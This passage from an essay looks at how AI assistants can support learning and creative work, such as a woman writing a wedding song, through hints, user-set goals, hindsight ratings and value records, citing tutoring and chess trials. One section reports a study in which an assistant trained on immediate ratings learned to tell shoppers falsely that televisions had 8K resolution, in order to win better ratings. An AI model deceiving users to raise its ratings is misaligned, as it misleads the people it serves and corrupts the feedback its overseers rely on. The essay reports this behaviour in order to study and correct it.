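The trial also doesn't show that hints made the difference. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* reports that the ordinary tutor gave the correct answer only 51% of the time. Students copied its mistakes onto their worksheets. Teachers' input probably made the other tutor more accurate as well as less likely to give away answers. A more reliable model that gave answers might have done less harm than the one in the trial, though students who copy correct answers still miss the practice.

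Other studies support this. In March 2026, researchers at Stanford's SCALE Initiative concluded in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* that tools designed for teaching, such as tutors that reason step by step instead of giving answers, show more promise than general-purpose ones. They had only 20 causal studies to draw on. By the initiative's November update there were 52, but the researchers still called the evidence sparse.

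AI companies now let users choose hints instead of answers. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in 2025, and Anthropic and Google introduced similar modes the same year. In study mode, ChatGPT asks guiding questions and checks the user's understanding instead of giving a quick answer. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* explained that the mode was, at launch, a set of written instructions to the ordinary model. OpenAI could revise these quickly, but the mode behaved inconsistently from one conversation to the next, and the company planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Liu and colleagues found that people who asked for hints did better later than people who took answers. They doubt that surface-level changes are enough, and want developers to optimise assistants for people's long-term capability and autonomy.

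OpenAI has tested study mode in a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students using Google Search and YouTube with the AI summaries switched off. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems cut into some students' study time. Because nobody in the trial used ordinary ChatGPT, the result suggests that study mode can be better than no AI, but it can't show that guiding questions are better than answers. OpenAI is now running a study with almost 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. It plans to track persistence and how far students direct their own work, which matter more for craft than an exam score.

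Calling an AI assistant a tutor doesn't guarantee that it benefits students. In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* compared sections of the same course and found that access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and students' activity on the course website by 0.90, a very large drop. Students may have consulted the assistant instead of taking part in the course.

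Nearly all of this research measures learning, but someone writing a song for fun may not care whether she learns anything, and a tutor that checked her understanding after each verse would exhaust her. Scaffolding for play should aim to keep the activity going. For example, an assistant might supply a rhyme when she is bored with looking for one and stay quiet when she is enjoying the search.

### Goals the user sets in advance

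The woman could also tell the assistant beforehand how she wants it to help, for example, "When I'm writing something for a friend, ask me questions and don't write whole lines." If she then sent a one-line request for a wedding song, the assistant would know that p is close to 1 and wouldn't need to ask what kind of help she wants. Withholding a finished verse would no longer be paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, since she has consented.

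Laukkonen and colleagues call this consented guidance and compare it to hiring a lawyer or a doctor. Clients want an expert's judgment, not just someone who carries out instructions, but they keep the final decision. Laukkonen and colleagues also accept that some people will want an assistant that simply does what it is told, and think those people should be able to have one.

The assistant has to remember the goal, apply it to the right tasks, and let the user drop it. It is often hard to tell which tasks the goal covers. A goal about writing for friends may or may not cover a toast at a colleague's retirement party, and it probably doesn't cover a text saying the user is running late. When the assistant is unsure, it needs to use the asking rule again, but with a much better estimate of p.

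Consent also reveals very little about what people want when it is the default. If a company's welcome screen has a box already ticked beside "Help me grow", most people will leave it ticked. People also need to choose the goals themselves. In the experiment in which an AI wrote people's goals for the year, participants felt much less committed to them than to goals they had written. Offering to draft a user's aims for her creative life would therefore be a bad way for an assistant to start.

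Even a freely chosen goal can become a burden. Derek, the would-be poet who comes to hate writing poems, would not want an assistant to hold him to his original plan. Users therefore have to be able to change their minds, but an assistant that drops a goal as soon as it becomes inconvenient won't help them much.

Small obstacles may be enough. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant, and they used it more when the obstacles to asking were smaller. Those who asked for help also did worse once it was gone, though they may have found the puzzles harder to begin with. The paper suggests that assistants could encourage a first attempt, delay their help or give partial hints. Most users would rightly be annoyed if a company imposed a five-minute wait on everyone, but the woman could reasonably choose one for her own songwriting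 to give herself time to think of a line.

### Ratings given after the event

Asking, hints and goals change what an assistant does in a particular conversation, but developers could also change what they reward in training. Raters have to predict how an answer will turn out, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the assistant can influence that prediction. It can earn a higher rating by making the outcome sound better, and training will then reinforce this behavior.

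The proposed remedy is to show raters what happened before they give a rating. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical, so a second AI model simulates them. This simulator doesn't rely on what the assistant told the user, so even if it makes mistakes, the assistant can't improve its rating by misleading it.

Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a shopping assistant. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see which televisions have it. During training, AI models played the customer, the rater and the simulator. An assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to tell customers that televisions had 8K when none did, while one trained on ratings given in hindsight told them the truth.

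Two hundred people then used one assistant or the other. They rated the assistant after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether the product was what they needed. Buyers could also return the product, which counted as regret.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
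| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

This is a large improvement, and people barely noticed the difference between the assistants until they learned the outcome. The result is good evidence that delayed ratings can correct for false promises.

A wedding song is a harder case than a television, because anyone can check whether a television has 8K. To train an assistant on the song, the simulator would have to predict whether the woman would later wish she had written it, which depends on much the same facts about her that the assistant was missing. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that unfold over many stages, and learning to enjoy songwriting is surely one.

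Real users could answer instead. A month after the wedding, the assistant might ask the woman whether she was glad it had written the song, but she would have nothing to compare it with. Developers could avoid this problem by asking a random half of users beforehand whether they wanted to write their own song, then comparing how satisfied the two halves were a month later.

The comparison would still be biased. People who had worked hard on their songs might rate the experience highly partly to justify the effort. And if people had stopped caring who wrote their songs because of years of ready-made ones, they would report no regrets, just as Bob the converted conspiracy theorist would. Delayed ratings can show what someone didn't know when she chose, but not whether to judge the choice by her earlier or later values.

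### Fuller records of what people value

A rating records which answer someone liked but not why. In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed having an AI interview people about what they pay attention to when they make a certain kind of choice, then write up each value on a short card. Other participants then judge whether one value is wiser than another in a particular situation. When they tried this with 500 Americans on divisive questions such as advice about abortion, 89% felt the process had represented them well.

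A card for the woman might read, "When I make something for a friend, I look for details that only the two of us would recognise." From this, an assistant could guess that she would want to choose the memories in the song herself but might not care who picked the chords.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from people to institutions. They propose "thick" models of value, which, as Laukkonen and colleagues summarise them, also cover practices, roles and institutional norms. They argue that developers need to align AI systems and organisations together. In the songwriting example, an assistant might have an excellent record of what the woman values and still ignore it if the company that runs it rewards only speed.

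An AI that writes the cards can attribute eloquent statements to people that they never made, and someone who reads a flattering description of her values may agree with it too easily. A detailed record of what moves a person is also very useful to anyone who wants to sell her something. The woman should therefore be able to read, correct and delete her card. Participants in the 2024 trial felt represented, but the trial didn't test whether an assistant with such a record leaves people more room for the things they enjoy doing.

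An assistant needs much less information about each person to follow standards attached to its role. People expect finished verses from a ghostwriter, but suggestions and perhaps some homework from a songwriting teacher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align AI systems with standards appropriate to their roles, which everyone with a stake in a role would negotiate and agree on. They expect this to produce many systems with different standards instead of one system that tries to satisfy everybody.

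This would give people a simple way to choose. The woman could open a songwriting coach if she wanted to write the song herself and a ghostwriter if she didn't. She would know what to expect from either, and nobody would have decided for her. But most people use one general-purpose assistant for everything, and her request doesn't make clear which role it should take. It is also uncertain who would negotiate. Professional songwriters, wedding guests and AI companies all have a stake in what a songwriting assistant does, and they want different things from it.

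### A test of where help should stop

Someone who wants to write a song may still want help with parts of it, and she has to decide how much help is too much. A 2026 proposal based on MacIntyre's idea of a practice offers a general answer by distinguishing two kinds of standard that people try to meet in practices such as chess, architecture or writing. A determinate standard, such as correct spelling or citation format, can be met in only one way. An indeterminate standard, such as beauty or persuasiveness, can be met in countless ways, so a person has to weigh the possibilities and choose.

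Under this proposal, AI that handles determinate standards is "tool AI" and leaves what matters to the person. AI that handles indeterminate standards is "substitutive AI", because it makes the choices through which people get the rewards of the practice. For example, a spell checker for the woman's lyrics is tool AI, while a program that writes her chorus is substitutive AI.

The proposal also includes a thought experiment, the hidden-output test. Someone finishes a piece of work, and a curtain immediately hides it from her. An interviewer who can still see the work asks how she tried to meet each indeterminate standard and where this shows in the result. A woman who wrote her own song could explain that she put the lake in the second verse because her friend nearly drowned there and still laughs about it. If she had typed one line and received the song, she would not know whether it mentioned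 a lake, or why. The test is meant as a rough check on one's own use of AI, not as an exam.

This seems a useful question for people to ask themselves, and an assistant can use it too. Before writing anything, it could ask the woman which choices she would like to be able to explain at the wedding. If she cares about the stories but not the rhyme scheme, the assistant will know roughly where to stop.

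The proposal is much less convincing about editing. It covers only first drafts, because someone who revises an AI's draft is reacting to choices the AI has already made. Suppose the woman starts with the assistant's song, dislikes it, and spends three evenings replacing the verses one by one until only the title is left. She could answer every question about the lyrics, so she would pass the hidden-output test, but the restriction to first drafts would still rule her out. Cao's account bases authorship on whether a person's reasons redirect the work as it develops. She is clearly the author by that standard, so the restriction should not apply to her.

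The worry behind it still has some merit, because a finished draft narrows the ideas people come up with, and someone who changes a few words may believe she has done more than she has. But the hidden-output test would already reveal this, because she could explain only the words she changed.

Editing is also a craft in its own right. People who arrange old tunes, cut films from other people's footage or translate poems do creative work, even though they start from choices somebody else made.

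Collaboration raises a similar difficulty for a pass-or-fail test. When two friends write a song together, each can explain only some of the choices, but neither has replaced the other. If the woman and an assistant take turns writing lines, she might be able to explain only half of the song and still have a wonderful evening. It would be better to ask how many of the choices she can explain and whether they include the ones she cares about.

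The division between tools and substitutes also allows some help that it should exclude. A crossword has exactly one correct solution, so its standard is determinate, and a program that filled in the whole grid would count as a tool, even though the fun is in finding the solution. The same problem arises for knitters who follow a pattern stitch by stitch and for the man who counts grass. The proposal doesn't settle how to treat cases where people find it meaningful to meet a determinate standard, and these examples suggest that such cases are common.

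Being able to explain a choice isn't quite the same as having made it. An improvising pianist may be unable to say why she played a phrase, while someone with a good memory could repeat the assistant's reasons for a chorus the assistant wrote. Nobody has tried the test on real users, though it would be easy enough to do. Researchers could interview people about songs they had written with different amounts of help and see whether those who explained more had also enjoyed the work more.

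### Unwanted questions, commercial pressure and broken resolutions

Some people want an assistant that never asks them anything. They may be busy, find it tiring to explain themselves, or already know what they want. Turning questions off should be as easy as turning them on, and the assistant shouldn't try to change their minds later. Letting people decide means that a few of them will miss something they would have enjoyed.

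Commercial pressure works against several of these proposals. If one assistant asks a question and a rival delivers the song, some users will switch to the rival. Companies that judge their models by immediate ratings may also never notice their mistakes. In the shopping study, the assistant that most buyers regretted listening to had a slightly higher immediate rating than the one that served them better.

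But a company that profits from the time people spend with its assistant has a motive to make it ask more questions and give smaller hints, whether or not users benefit. To an outsider, this could look like scaffolding. Checking whether people finish more songs, or only have longer conversations about them, could help distinguish the two.

Even without such pressure, options that require regular use may reach very few people. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports a rule of thumb in educational technology that about 5% of students use a tool as its makers recommend. An AI mathematics tutor called Goblins did better in Arizona, where teachers assigned the problems. Half of 6,000 middle-school students solved at least two problems a week, although only 6% used it for half an hour a week. Adults writing songs at home have no teacher to assign the work, so they may use an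 assistant less regularly.

The hardest obstacle may be that people ignore their own goals. In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani studied this with more than 200 chess-club students over 12 weeks. The students used an app to play against a chess engine matched to their level. When a position contained an important opportunity, the app alerted them without revealing the move. If they missed it, the app showed them the best move and explained it. A randomly chosen group got the same alerts but could also press a button to see the best move at any time.

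INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students who could press a button for AI help improved by 30%, while those without the button improved by 64%. The students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made the training less rewarding and left them feeling less accomplished. They knew they were relying on it too much, but their use still rose from about five times a game in the first week to 11 by the last.

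Of these trials, this one comes closest to play, and it suggests that answers on demand can reduce enjoyment as well as learning. Asking for help did harm when the position was difficult but within the student's reach. It made little difference when the position was trivial or far too hard, which fits the idea that a good assistant should help most when someone is stuck. Students who already spent a lot of time on chess were harmed less by having the button, but stronger players were no better than beginners at resisting it.

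Poulidis, writing for INSEAD Knowledge, concludes that organisations should resist giving learners unlimited control. That is sensible for a training programme that people join to improve, but it would be a poor rule for a general-purpose assistant, since most of its users haven't signed up to improve at anything. An assistant should instead let people remove the button themselves. The woman could tell it not to write whole lines of this song and to delay any change to that instruction until the next morning, so that she couldn't undo it in a moment of frustration late at night. The trial doesn't show that people would choose such a lock, because participants didn't choose their groups.

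A gentler approach would be to teach people when to ask for help. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a system that does this while people solve problems. Participants liked it, and one valued it as a middle way between staying stuck and giving up on learning. But they reported no more improvement in managing their effort and seeking help than participants without the coaching, so people may like a tool that encourages restraint without learning restraint from it.

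An assistant also can't easily tell a lapse from a change of mind. If the woman keeps overriding her rule about whole lines, she may be giving in to tiredness, or she may have discovered that she doesn't enjoy writing songs. The assistant can't tell which from her past instructions or from how often she presses the button. It could let the rule expire after a few months and ask whether she wants to renew it, and if she says no, it should write the next song.
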